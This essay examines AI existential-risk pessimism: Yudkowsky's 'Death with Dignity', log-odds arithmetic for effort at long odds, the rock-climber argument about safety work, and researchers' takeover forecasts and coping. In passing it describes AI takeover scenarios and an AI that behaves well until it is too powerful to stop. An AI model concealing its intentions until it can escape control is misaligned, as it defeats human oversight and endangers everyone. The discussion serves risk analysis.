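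Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, thought the zero in "Death with Dignity" was obviously not literal. He took it to mean a chance so low that it is hard to say how low, and one that could improve a lot without reaching 10%. He would have been shocked if Yudkowsky's figure had turned out to be one in a billion. He found one in 100,000 less unbelievable, though it was also much lower than his own estimate. Yudkowsky would have been a fatalist if he had meant a literal zero, but not if he meant any of these figures.

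The title caused a different problem by presenting one man's way of coping as an organization's plan. One reader asked, "completely seriously", how people on the forum could help now that MIRI had changed its strategy. Another thought the headline would be more accurate, in some ways, if it said that Yudkowsky was announcing on MIRI's behalf that MIRI had adopted the strategy.

Yudkowsky had used similar words before. In a discussion published in November 2021, he said that people could prepare for an unknown "miracle" by trying to die with more dignity, since that would leave them better placed to take advantage of it. By a miracle he meant reality turning out easier than his model predicted. He stated this purpose alongside the phrase, and he didn't present dying with dignity as MIRI's policy.

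### What MIRI had decided

Bensinger later posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares had read and endorsed. He wrote that the essay honestly described Yudkowsky's outlook and a mindset Yudkowsky found fairly motivating. As far as he knew, only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes. He saw part of the title's joke as being that neither a high p(doom) nor a mental device for living with it is a strategy.

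| Possible meaning | Bensinger's answer |
|---|---|
| A plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thinks success is very unlikely and will act accordingly | True |
| Everyone on the research team thinks success is extremely unlikely, say below 5% | False |
| MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of "death with dignity" | False |
| MIRI has given up on reducing existential risk from AI | "False, obviously" |
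| MIRI will refuse to become more optimistic if the situation improves | "False, obviously" |

Even the first of these was less of a change than the title suggested. In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, Soares saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. After a conference in Puerto Rico, where important people in the field seemed cooperative and well informed, he put humanity's chances in double digits for a while. He lowered them again when the political situation got worse and he decided that those people were less well informed than he had thought. He kept working on the problem throughout.

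Bensinger's evidence that the staff disagreed was a survey he had run in May 2021, in which five MIRI researchers gave answers of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. They were estimating the chance that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The question had no time limit and covered not only extinction but possibly also a future in which people survive with a small part of what they could have had. A respondent who didn't name an employer pointed out that, read literally, it could even cover a future far better than the present, if that future could have been drastically better still.

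The MIRI researchers seem to have read the question in slightly different ways. The one who answered 96% mentioned "instant death" in a comment. One of those who answered 70% thought a lot depended on whether "wanted" referred to people's current values or to their values after reflection. The five researchers' answers varied more, from 26% to 98%, on a companion question about the chance of a similar loss of value because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. The researcher who answered 26% thought that somebody might solve alignment, but that the company building the AI might then apply the solution badly or not at all.

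A 70% chance of losing most of the future's value to misaligned AI leaves at most a 30% chance of success. Three of the five therefore allowed for a chance well above 5%, which supports Bensinger's point that the pessimism wasn't uniform, but only weakly. He had sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI, and the five who named it as their employer had answered almost a year before the essay came out. Bensinger acknowledged that they might not be typical, though he didn't think the range of views had changed much since. The five were more pessimistic than most of the 44 people who responded across the field, whose median answer to the same question was 30%.

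The survey didn't ask whether anyone planned to stop working, so it can't show that MIRI was carrying on. Bensinger's reply to one reader is better evidence. The reader had complained that Yudkowsky seemed to think nearly every approach would fail and hadn't explained what other researchers should do instead. Bensinger recommended trying new approaches to alignment, finding ways to understand current AI models, and building teams that could run good experiments if a promising idea turned up. He also objected to what he took to be a demand that pessimistic views meet a stricter standard than optimistic ones.

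### How readers took it

The best-known objection came from a reader who wrote that, whatever the odds, trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". The reader wanted a wonderful future, doubted they would fight nearly as hard for dignity, and expected the essay to push people into "ineffective doomerism". The objection doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's estimate being wrong. Bensinger took it as a disagreement about motivation and suggested people try both attitudes and keep whichever works for them.

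Another reader felt MIRI's staff would be giving up the fight "in some senses" if they aimed their thinking at dying with more dignity instead of winning the future, even if they all still came to work. Someone in the field replied that they hadn't been optimistic when they started and wouldn't quit over a little more gloom. Jeffrey Ladish proposed a different slogan, "play to your outs". A commenter in the thread *Okay, but isn't "playing to your outs" encouraging people to do crazy* didn't think finding one's outs was a different challenge from increasing dignity.

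Some readers were badly upset. One said the essay had brought them to tears, and another said they were going drinking. Months later, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that the essay was almost the sole cause of "pretty bad mental health issues for a few months" for them and, they thought, many others. The reader now recoiled at the word "dignity" in MIRI's writing. The person who replied apologized, agreed that the April Fools' framing had been a mistake, and suggested that someone publish instructions for making a browser replace the word with a sillier one.

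The same reader had a good argument against the phrase. If dignity only means better odds of survival, people could aim to survive and talk about improving the odds. The word adds only its connotations, and those were what had hurt. Yudkowsky might reply that he wanted the connotations, because they gave people a goal they could care about without fooling themselves about their chances. That seems to have worked for some. One reader said that the essay, together with a technical report, had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, and set aside four days to begin. Comments like these come from people who felt strongly enough to write, so we can't tell from them how the essay affected most readers.

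### Which misreadings the essay invited

A newcomer to the forum asked why everyone there agreed that AI would destroy the planet and that there was no hope for survival. Bensinger answered that "no hope" was an overstatement. He was right about Yudkowsky's view, but the newcomer had mostly repeated the summary. Similarly, people who believed that MIRI had a new strategy had taken the title literally, and those who suspected a joke could cite Yudkowsky's own statement that it was one.

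It is harder to justify the view that Yudkowsky wanted people to stop working. He raises that interpretation himself and calls it ridiculous, and his definition of dignity only makes sense if people keep trying. He is just as clear that they shouldn't lie or do anything desperate. But all of this comes well into a very long essay, so anyone who knew only the title would have missed it.

The reader who called "Death with Dignity" giving up on an emotional level understood it fairly well, because Yudkowsky did want people to stop being emotionally invested in survival. Whether that amounts to giving up depends on whether people can work hard for something without that investment. The reader expected to work less hard without it, while Yudkowsky thought that people who need to believe in victory end up deceiving themselves, and each may have been right about some people.

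Another commenter thought a blunter statement would have reassured some readers: "Even though we've given up hope, we're not giving up the fight." That would have been much clearer than the title, but it might not have been true of everyone at MIRI, since one of the five researchers in Bensinger's survey had left room for a one-in-three chance of a good outcome.

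## When is effort worth making at long odds?

Someone who works on a problem she expects to lose may be spending her time well or badly, whatever her mood. To find out which, she has to compare the chance of success if she makes the effort with the chance if she doesn't:

value of trying = [P(success | effort) − P(success | no effort)] × value of success − cost of effort

Whether effort is worth making depends on how much it raises the chance of success, and it can raise that chance even when success is unlikely. If the researcher thinks her work would raise humanity's chance of survival from 5% to 6%, she has a better reason to do it than to join a project that will almost certainly succeed without her. A fatalist believes effort would not change the chance at all, so he sees it as a burden with no benefit.

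Long odds still matter, because they limit how far a given improvement can move the probability.

### The logistic curve

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, p/(1 − p), so a 1% chance means odds of 1:99. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If L is the natural logarithm, solving for p gives the logistic curve:

L = ln(p / (1 − p)), so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

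The curve is shaped like a stretched S, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope is

dp/dL = e^(−L) / (1 + e^(−L))² = p(1 − p)

because 1/(1 + e^(−L)) is p and e^(−L)/(1 + e^(−L)) is 1 − p. The slope peaks at 0.25 when p is 50%. It is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.0099 at 1%, so a small improvement in log odds adds about 25 times as many percentage points at 50% as at 1%.

Bigger improvements follow the same pattern. Doubling even odds gives 2:1, which is 66.7%, a gain of almost 17 points. Doubling 1:99 gives 2:99, which is 1.98%, a gain of less than one point. But seven doublings in a row, starting from 1%, go a long way:

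| Doublings | Odds | Chance of success | Points added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:99 | 1.0% | |
| 1 | 2:99 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4:99 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 8:99 | 7.5% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 16:99 | 13.9% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 32:99 | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| 6 | 64:99 | 39.3% | 14.8 |
| 7 | 128:99 | 56.4% | 17.1 |

Suppose seven people each contribute one doubling. The first adds one point and the seventh adds 17, but the seventh isn't 17 times as useful. If any one of them had stayed at home, the final odds would have been 64:99, and the chance of success would have been 39% instead of 56%. Given the other six, then, each person made a difference of 17 points. (Nobody can claim those 17 points as a private share, because seven such shares would come to about 120 points and the group gained only 55.)

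So the first contributor's work might be worth one point or 17, depending on whether anyone joins her, which is a good reason to care about recruiting. But if her 1% already allows for everything other people are likely to do, adding their work to it would count that work twice.

This arithmetic also assumes that each person can double humanity's odds of surviving AI, and nobody has measured how much work that takes. Later doublings might be much harder. If each took twice as much work as the one before, the seventh would take 64 times as much work as the first for about 17 times the gain, and the first would produce the largest gain per unit of work.

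Yudkowsky measures "dignity" in the log odds of humanity's survival because early contributions look worthless in rounded percentages. On his scale, doubling the odds adds one bit, whether they start out tiny or even.

Bits measure progress, however, and people care about survival for its own sake. Between two sure improvements to the same problem, the one that adds more bits also adds more probability, so both measures favor the same choice. They can disagree when someone is choosing between problems. Adding a bit to a one-in-a-million chance brings as much dignity as adding a bit to an even chance, but the second adds about 170,000 times as much probability.

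### Easing off, and doing something else

By 2022, Yudkowsky was trying a little less hard, and he gave the shape of the curve as one reason. He wrote that the times that matter most are those when the curve is steep. Someone can reason this way without despairing, just as a shopkeeper can work shorter hours in February than in December without having lost heart.

How much to reduce effort at long odds depends on the stakes. Suppose one researcher can add a thousandth of a doubling to humanity's odds of survival. In a world of eight billion people, that saves about 1.4 million lives in expectation if humanity has an even chance of surviving, and about 55,000 if it has a 1% chance. Most people would still consider saving 55,000 lives a good career. But both estimates depend on the thousandth, which is an invented number, and a researcher who overestimates her influence a hundredfold will overestimate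 the number of lives saved by as much.

Improving the odds by a small percentage raises the chance of survival in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the current chance. By that measure alone, a researcher who gives humanity a 5% chance has as much reason to try as one who gives it 95%, though people rarely ask the second why she bothers. The same improvement adds most when the estimate is near 50%. In *Success without dignity*, Holden Karnofsky disagrees with Yudkowsky and sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field hardly grows. If "nontrivial" meant 10%, doubling the odds would add about eight percentage points, compared with one point at 1%. A more hopeful estimate can therefore be a reason to work harder, up to about 50%.

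Effort also has to beat the alternatives. Yudkowsky had used the curve to argue for quitting in a fictional 2017 dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a company that makes trading drones, and its boss isn't interested in security. She begs Coral, a security expert, to help, because raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good. Coral replies that hard work doesn't add ten percentage points to a project like this. Tactful advice might improve the odds fivefold, from 1,000,000:1 against to 200,000:1 against, which still rounds to 0.0%. She would gladly push a project with a 15% chance toward 30% or 80%, but she thinks people have to give up on projects they can't save.

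Amber's situation differs from the one in "Death with Dignity", which is why this looks like the opposite of the advice given there. She could try to get somebody else to build safer drones, though Coral thinks that would be hard. A pessimist about AI can't apply the same triage to human survival as a whole, because humanity has no other planet to switch to, but she can apply it to particular plans. If one alignment method has a one-in-a-million chance and a treaty has one in fifty, she should probably work on the treaty, and if she has no talent for treaties, she might do more good by preventing pandemics. Leaving AI for that reason wouldn't really be resignation, because she would still be trying to save people.

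### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish wrote *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* as a friendly amendment to Yudkowsky's essay. He took the slogan from the card game Magic: The Gathering, after a colleague, Eli Rose, pointed out how good players behave when they are losing. An "out" is a card that would still let them win. Suppose a player has one more draw before her opponent finishes the game, and 2 of the 40 cards left in her deck would save her. She will lose if she spends her resources on limiting the damage, but saving them for one of those two cards gives her a 5% chance of winning.

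The advice is to choose actions that would help in the cases where success is possible. The researcher could apply it to her own 5%. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that alignment is easier than it looks, in which case humanity has an even chance, and a 90% chance that it is too hard for anyone. Nothing she does will matter in the hard case, so she should pick the project that would help most in the easy one. If that project doubled the odds there, from 1:1 to 2:1, the overall chance would rise from 5% to 6.7%, less than the 9.5% she would get by doubling the overall odds. She can reason this way without believing that alignment is easy.

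Ladish thinks his strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. He found the medical associations of "dying with dignity" depressing. A Magic player looking for outs is careful and absorbed, knows she will probably lose, and stops trying only when the game is over. Ladish also wanted to keep hoping for survival. Thinking about how good the future could be helps him get up in the morning, and he sees no conflict between that and accepting grim probabilities. He later mentioned that hearing Yudkowsky say every plan would fail had hurt a leading alignment researcher's motivation. That is one anecdote, and Ladish was confident only about which slogan worked for him.

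Readers' main objection was that Magic players know what is in their decks, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity could survive. Someone who plays to the one out they can think of may ruin other outs they never noticed. For example, a hostile campaign to slow down an AI company might gain time but destroy the trust a later agreement would need. Another reader imagined a hundred people playing to a hundred different outs and getting in one another's way.

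Ladish had anticipated some of this. He wrote that a person who can't see an out should look for one instead of settling for the nearest thing to it, such as by searching for alignment strategies, finding exceptional researchers, or working out policies that would buy time. He also said that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. These answers are sensible, but they make the slogan less useful. "Look for outs" is good advice for people who don't know what their outs are, and following it resembles ordinary research more than a daring last move.

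### Assuming the bad news away

In "Death with Dignity", an imagined questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and has heard strong arguments that it won't work. He asks whether he should act as if the arguments are wrong, since everyone is dead anyway if they are right.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody bets everything on an improbable assumption only once. People set aside one discouraging fact because they would be doomed if it were true, then do the same with the next. He writes that if this were ever justified, a person could do it exactly once, and most people don't keep count.

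Suppose the researcher's colleague has a plan that needs five pieces of good news. AI progress must slow down, the leading companies must share their safety research, governments must cooperate, today's methods must still work on much smarter systems, and AI systems must check one another honestly. He gives each a 30% chance. After the first assumption he is planning for a world with a 30% chance of being real, and after the others the figure falls to 9%, 2.7%, 0.81% and finally

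0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243, or about 0.24%

This holds if the five are independent. If they tend to come true together, the joint probability could be as high as 30%, and if some of them exclude each other, it could be zero. But because 30% each sounds moderate, the colleague may well feel his plan is realistic when it applies in about one world in 400.

Even a perfect plan for that world would add at most 0.24 percentage points to humanity's chances, and it could easily subtract more. If the unexpected good luck that Yudkowsky wants people to be ready for gives humanity a 1% chance, and the colleague's plan takes so much money and talent that it cuts this to 0.7%, the 0.3-point loss outweighs the gain. "We're dead anyway" is a sound premise only if humanity has no chance at all without the assumption, which is a very confident belief.

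Ladish expects any successful plan to need several unlikely things to go right, so the probabilities multiply along his critical path just as they do in the colleague's plan. He still thinks it legitimate to work on one of those things even if the others probably won't happen, provided it is necessary for avoiding extinction. The colleague's five assumptions are necessary only for the colleague's plan. Work on something humanity needs in every scenario where it survives keeps its value even if a particular plan fails.

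Several unlikely ways to survive can together give humanity a much better chance than any one of them alone. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy us, or people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Any one is enough. If each has only a 10% chance, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.9 to the fourth power, or 65.6%, so humanity has a 34.4% chance of surviving. The same low figures would give a far smaller chance if survival required all four.

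Wild schemes also tempt people at long odds because the logistic curve bends upward below 50%, so a gamble can raise the average chance of success even if it is as likely to hurt as to help. Suppose survival has a 1% chance, and a drastic scheme is equally likely to multiply the odds by 16 or divide them by 16. On average the scheme adds no bits, but the chance of survival would rise to 13.9% if it helped and fall to 0.06% if it hurt, an average of about 7%. Someone who cared only about survival should take that gamble, while someone who wanted to maximize expected bits would be indifferent.

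Yudkowsky's unit therefore removes an incentive to gamble. One reader thought this was the real difference between him and Ladish: Yudkowsky doesn't trust anybody to think sanely about plans that lose log odds on average but would win if some assumption held. That distrust seems reasonable, because people can invent a winning scenario much more easily than they can check it. But if someone really had the gamble I just described, counting bits would be a poor way to decide.

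### The doomed rock climber

In all these cases, well-aimed effort could at worst waste somebody's time. But Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that safety work might make things worse even when it works as intended.

They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't get her to the top, so she will fall from a height that could kill her instead of one that would break a few bones. It would be wrong to give her the chalk. The argument about AI has four premises:

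1. A safety failure will certainly happen. (They suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should stop providing safety measures of this kind. Failure is certain with or without them, and they change only its size.

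If a pessimist puts the risk of catastrophe at 95% rather than 100%, that alone doesn't make effort worthwhile, because a failed attempt can be worse than none. Suppose a climber without chalk will fall from a low height, a loss of 1. With chalk, she will either reach the top, with no loss, or fall from a greater height, a loss of 10. If her chance of reaching the top with chalk is s, her average loss is 10 × (1 − s), which is less than 1 only if s is above 90%. A 5% chance is far too low, unless reaching the top is worth a great deal in itself.

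The result changes if the low fall is as bad as the high one, because then any chance of reaching the top, however small, is a reason to hand the climber the chalk. So the argument depends on early failures being much milder than late ones. Cappelen and colleagues think of AI as a danger that grows gradually, and contrast this with Yudkowsky's fear of a system that arrives suddenly and threatens everyone at once. Someone who shares his fear doesn't expect early failures to be mild. Cappelen and colleagues also concede that if there is a height above which every fall is fatal, the argument applies only below it, though they add that AI might do worse things than kill us all.

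Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny the first premise. They have to believe that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because if failures only become rarer, the AI will be more powerful by the time one happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve this fast, since every safety measure relies at some point on fallible people or devices, and preventing all harm takes precision that causing harm doesn't. Even if safety usually stayed ahead, one lapse at the wrong time could be disastrous. These are good reasons to expect a serious accident eventually, but weaker reasons to be certain of one, and they don't show that the accident will cause extinction.

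Others accept that a failure will come and try to soften it, as a net would soften the climber's fall. Cappelen and colleagues answer that softening a disaster is often harder than causing one, and that trying to do so may also delay the failure. But they allow that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they help the climber get higher and also give her something to grab when she slips. She may then fall from further up but hurt herself less. Plenty of safety work might be more like handles than chalk. For example, a reliable way to shut down a misbehaving system could prevent some failures and limit the damage from those that still happen.

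The third reply is that later failures count as well as the first. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. If they do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. They should obviously save the village anyway, because fewer people will die overall. Cappelen and colleagues agree about this case but doubt that AI is similar, since a small early disaster might frighten people into preventing a larger one. They admit that this complicates the answer.

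In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen and colleagues, one reader objected that it overlooked the main safety measure that people like Yudkowsky propose, which is to stop AI development. Stopping is like getting the climber off the rock, and it doesn't lead to a more powerful AI at the first failure. This seems to me the best reply on policy, and the paper lists a ban on some AI research among its possible consequences. Another reader, who works on alignment methods, accepted that the criticism applied to their own proposals.

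*AI Survival Stories* contains a milder version of the argument. In its example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because nothing happens, nobody halts the research, and a later system gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. Preventing the accident removed a chance of a ban. The precedents are mixed: the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. Hawthorne and his co-authors don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen, since the accident would do harm and might not lead to a ban.

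Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that anyone may accept a much higher risk of serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, a huge one might come too late, and a dangerous system might give no warning, behaving well until it was too powerful to stop. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they don't support causing or allowing accidents, and want people to be ready to push for a ban when one occurs. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, thinks they haven't shown that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. They answer that none of their challenges proves alignment will fail, so safety work could still succeed. Sterri and Skjelbred point out that safety work has a political use even if it fails, because people who did nothing to prevent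 an accident will find it hard to persuade anyone afterwards.

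## How do researchers with high estimates describe their feelings and plans?

The researcher at dinner is invented, but real people in her position have publicly said what they expect. Some have also described how they feel, what they are doing, and what they want others to do. They tend to say all of this at once, so a listener can easily mistake a forecast for a description of how they feel.

### Christiano's forecasts and requests

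Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. On September 9, 2026, he explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) why he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He added that he had no model behind these figures and gave them only to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is.

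Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton. He opened by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in control and anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

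Christiano gave several figures that autumn, for slightly different events. Wells reports one from the lectures. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (Wilkins, 2026), which relies partly on a Gizmodo report, quotes another. Christiano gave two more in a podcast interview on November 16, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Condition | Estimate |
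|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | All things considered | 4% within one year, 15% within three |
| November lectures | AI takeover | Development goes as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" within three years |
| November lectures | Death, enslavement or other damage that ends normal life | All things considered | "Maybe 20 percent" within one year |
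| November 16 | AI takeover | All things considered | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" within one year |
| November 16 | AI takeover | Developers take no precautions that would slow them much | Significantly more than 10% within one year |

The coin flip covers three years of development at top speed, and the 20% includes more kinds of harm than a takeover, so neither can be compared directly with the 4%. The closest comparison is between the 4% in September and "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" in November, which Constantin (2026) rounds to 10% in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The November wording doesn't necessarily mean his estimate had risen, because 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in terms of ratios. It is four times 1%, while 10% is two and a half times 4%. He had probably become more worried, though. Constantin reports that he pointed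 to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

Christiano's most quoted sentence came from the same lectures. He said that for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die, and Gibbs (2026) used the claim as a headline, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*. A most likely cause only has to be likelier than any other cause, so he could say this without expecting most of the audience to die that way. Cancer causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada. If AI killed a fifth of the audience and cancer killed a quarter of the rest, each would account for 20%, so any chance of death from AI above one in five would make his sentence true. Wells's subtitle says he believes AI will "probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim than he makes in the passages Wells quotes. There, he calls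 a takeover a coin flip at top speed, and thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die if one happened.

Christiano's feelings are harder to judge. He called a takeover "a terrible situation", recent progress "extremely alarming" and the outlook "very dire", but those words describe the world. In September he said he was "excited" to join the board and "encouraged" that other members took the danger seriously. On the podcast he said he was worried. A person can be both excited about a new job and worried about the future, and none of this shows despair or rules it out.

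His requests became more urgent. In September he wanted AI developers to strengthen their safety measures, slow down as necessary, share evidence about the risks and work toward common standards. He also thought governments would need to coordinate, at home and internationally. By November he wanted developers to slow down immediately, though not to abandon AI. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him asking for "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" while companies build better safeguards.

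On the podcast he said more specifically that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security. He said very unskilled intruders had recently gained enough access to systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. If a company keeps improving its methods and slows down only when it sees its models going wrong, a hostile country may already have stolen the methods and be racing ahead, making it very hard for the company to stay slow. Fixing security first would make it easier to stop later. He thought the security work would take at least some months, and possibly six to twelve. Constantin reports that he admitted few people share this view, and that he thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one.

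He made these arguments as a private citizen, but he gave a similar reason for joining the board, which was that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. He is not a fatalist, because his coin-flip forecast depends on a condition he is trying to change.

### One resignation and one reply

The day before Christiano's announcement, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In his resignation post on X, he accused both companies of racing toward superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His statement includes a date but no probability, since "could" is compatible with 2% or 80%, and it describes his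 colleagues' beliefs as much as his own.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they are under, though he didn't call it fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards of the AI systems they build but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He didn't want private companies alone to decide whether to build such systems.

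Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, adds that Coxon still held equity in OpenAI. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its rivals, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He also said, "The word doom is kind of silly," and pointed out that serious people in the industry openly discuss human extinction. He didn't sound despondent, and may have meant that the word makes a real danger sound like a joke.

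Coxon left the AI industry altogether, but he showed no sign of having given up and kept trying to change what the industry does. More than 100 million people saw his posts within a day, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. By Sunday Coxon was on national television, in an interview that ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) covers.

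Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to the resignation post the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Hubinger stayed in his job, and the words Stanciuc quotes contain no request to anyone. Their only hint of a feeling is an exclamation mark, which could express exasperation or just emphasis.

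Stanciuc thinks Hubinger and Coxon both faced the argument that nobody can safely stop alone, and that only Hubinger found it good enough to keep working under. This is plausible, but their jobs differed too. A pretraining researcher helps make models more capable, so if he comes to think that capable models are the danger, he may do some good just by stopping. An alignment researcher who stops takes away some of the work that might prevent the catastrophe. Two people could therefore agree about the risk, and even about the company, and still have good reasons to make opposite choices.

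### Bloom's grief and Yudkowsky's distaste for drama

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (April 2025), Ruben Bloom, who helps run LessWrong, described the "utterly crushing weight" of expecting to lose everything and everyone he values within a decade or two. He compared it to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that the patient is everyone, including himself. The illness has no known treatment, though with heroic effort he might find a wild experimental one.

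Bloom writes that he cries because he no longer expects technology to let people live for thousands of years. He had become a father the year before, and he doesn't know whether his daughter will live to be a teenager. His wife wrote the baby a letter saying that they might not be able to offer her a good world but could offer her a house filled with love.

Late in the guide, almost in passing, he estimates the chance that humanity gets lucky and things go well: "3% chance? 5%? Not sure." One commenter's feelings differed from their explicit estimate. They put the chance of doom at 90–95% but added that, emotionally, nine-to-one odds feel like "that's what's happening".

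Bloom keeps trying anyway. He isn't certain enough of failure to quit, and he thinks the future could be so enormous that even a small chance of it is worth a lot. He also asks what a good person would do in such times, and doubts that they would retire to the countryside. In a footnote he adds that fighting isn't fun but giving up would feel worse. His feelings are therefore part of his reason to go on, whereas the friend at dinner assumed that feeling awful would make someone stop.

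He calls his work "creating space for miracles", using "miracles" much as Yudkowsky had, and thinks the work probably won't help. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that people can sacrifice a little less when the chance of success is so low that extra effort barely raises it. He spends some of the time this frees on meals, music, long drives and his daughter. Thoughts of doom sometimes make that time a bit worse, and he enjoys it more when he doesn't fight them.

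Bloom has hope by the standard account, but he may well lack it on Chignell's focus theory. He rejects "finding hope because 'there's a chance'", since he thinks this tends to distort people's plans, and he deliberately looks at the doom, even calling himself a "Looker". He is about as close as a real person comes to the despairing colleague who turns up at the office every day, though he also writes of calm and of satisfaction in living well.

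He directs most of his requests to people who already share his forecast. He asks them to make room for painful feelings rather than escape them by believing something more pleasant or never thinking about the subject. His approach draws on therapies that teach acceptance, but he asks people to accept only their feelings, and still wants the situation changed if anyone can change it. He also tells people to sleep, see their friends and keep their hobbies, and suggests that someone who can think of nothing but doom may need treatment for that.

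One reader thought that Bloom's approach resembled obsessive-compulsive disorder, with mental rituals to keep a high estimate in mind for as many hours a day as possible. The reader suggested privately spending a few minutes making the best case that the risk is close to zero. Bloom would probably object to adopting a belief for its effect on his mood, but briefly trying out an argument is hardly self-deception.

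In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky explains how he is coping with the end of the world, a question journalists often ask him. He gives no probability, but he describes the end as "approaching along its default course", which leaves room for another course. He describes three methods and expects almost nobody to be able to copy them.

The first comes from writing fiction. A character who goes mad because the world is ending is a cliché, and he doesn't want to write himself that way. He suspects that many journalists want a story about his tortured soul. The second is a reminder that the end of the world isn't about him. He spent his teenage years trying to speed up self-improving AI, which he considers a mistake. He reviewed it, changed his policies and went back to work, because a great show of regret would have made the story about him again.

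The third method is simply deciding to stay sane, which he explains by comparing it to getting out of bed. On rare occasions when he can't get up, he pictures himself rising in a few seconds and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he doesn't have to believe anything false about how likely he is to get up. He thinks people can break down in a similar way, by expecting to until the expectation works as an instruction, so he chooses not to give himself that instruction.

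Yudkowsky thinks people can often choose whether to engage in drama and the crazy behavior that goes with it, but he doesn't claim they can choose whether to feel anguish. He allows that suffering may be as direct as the pain of a hand on a hot stove, which doesn't depend on what the person expects. He knows of no simple way to switch suffering off and hasn't looked for a complicated one. He also accepts that some people's troubles come from brain chemistry and need medication. He objected to public breakdowns in "Death with Dignity" and later added that they are self-centered.

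The two men agree more than their tone suggests. Neither will change a belief to feel better, and both think that a person in pain can still choose what to do. They disagree mainly about whether to share the pain.

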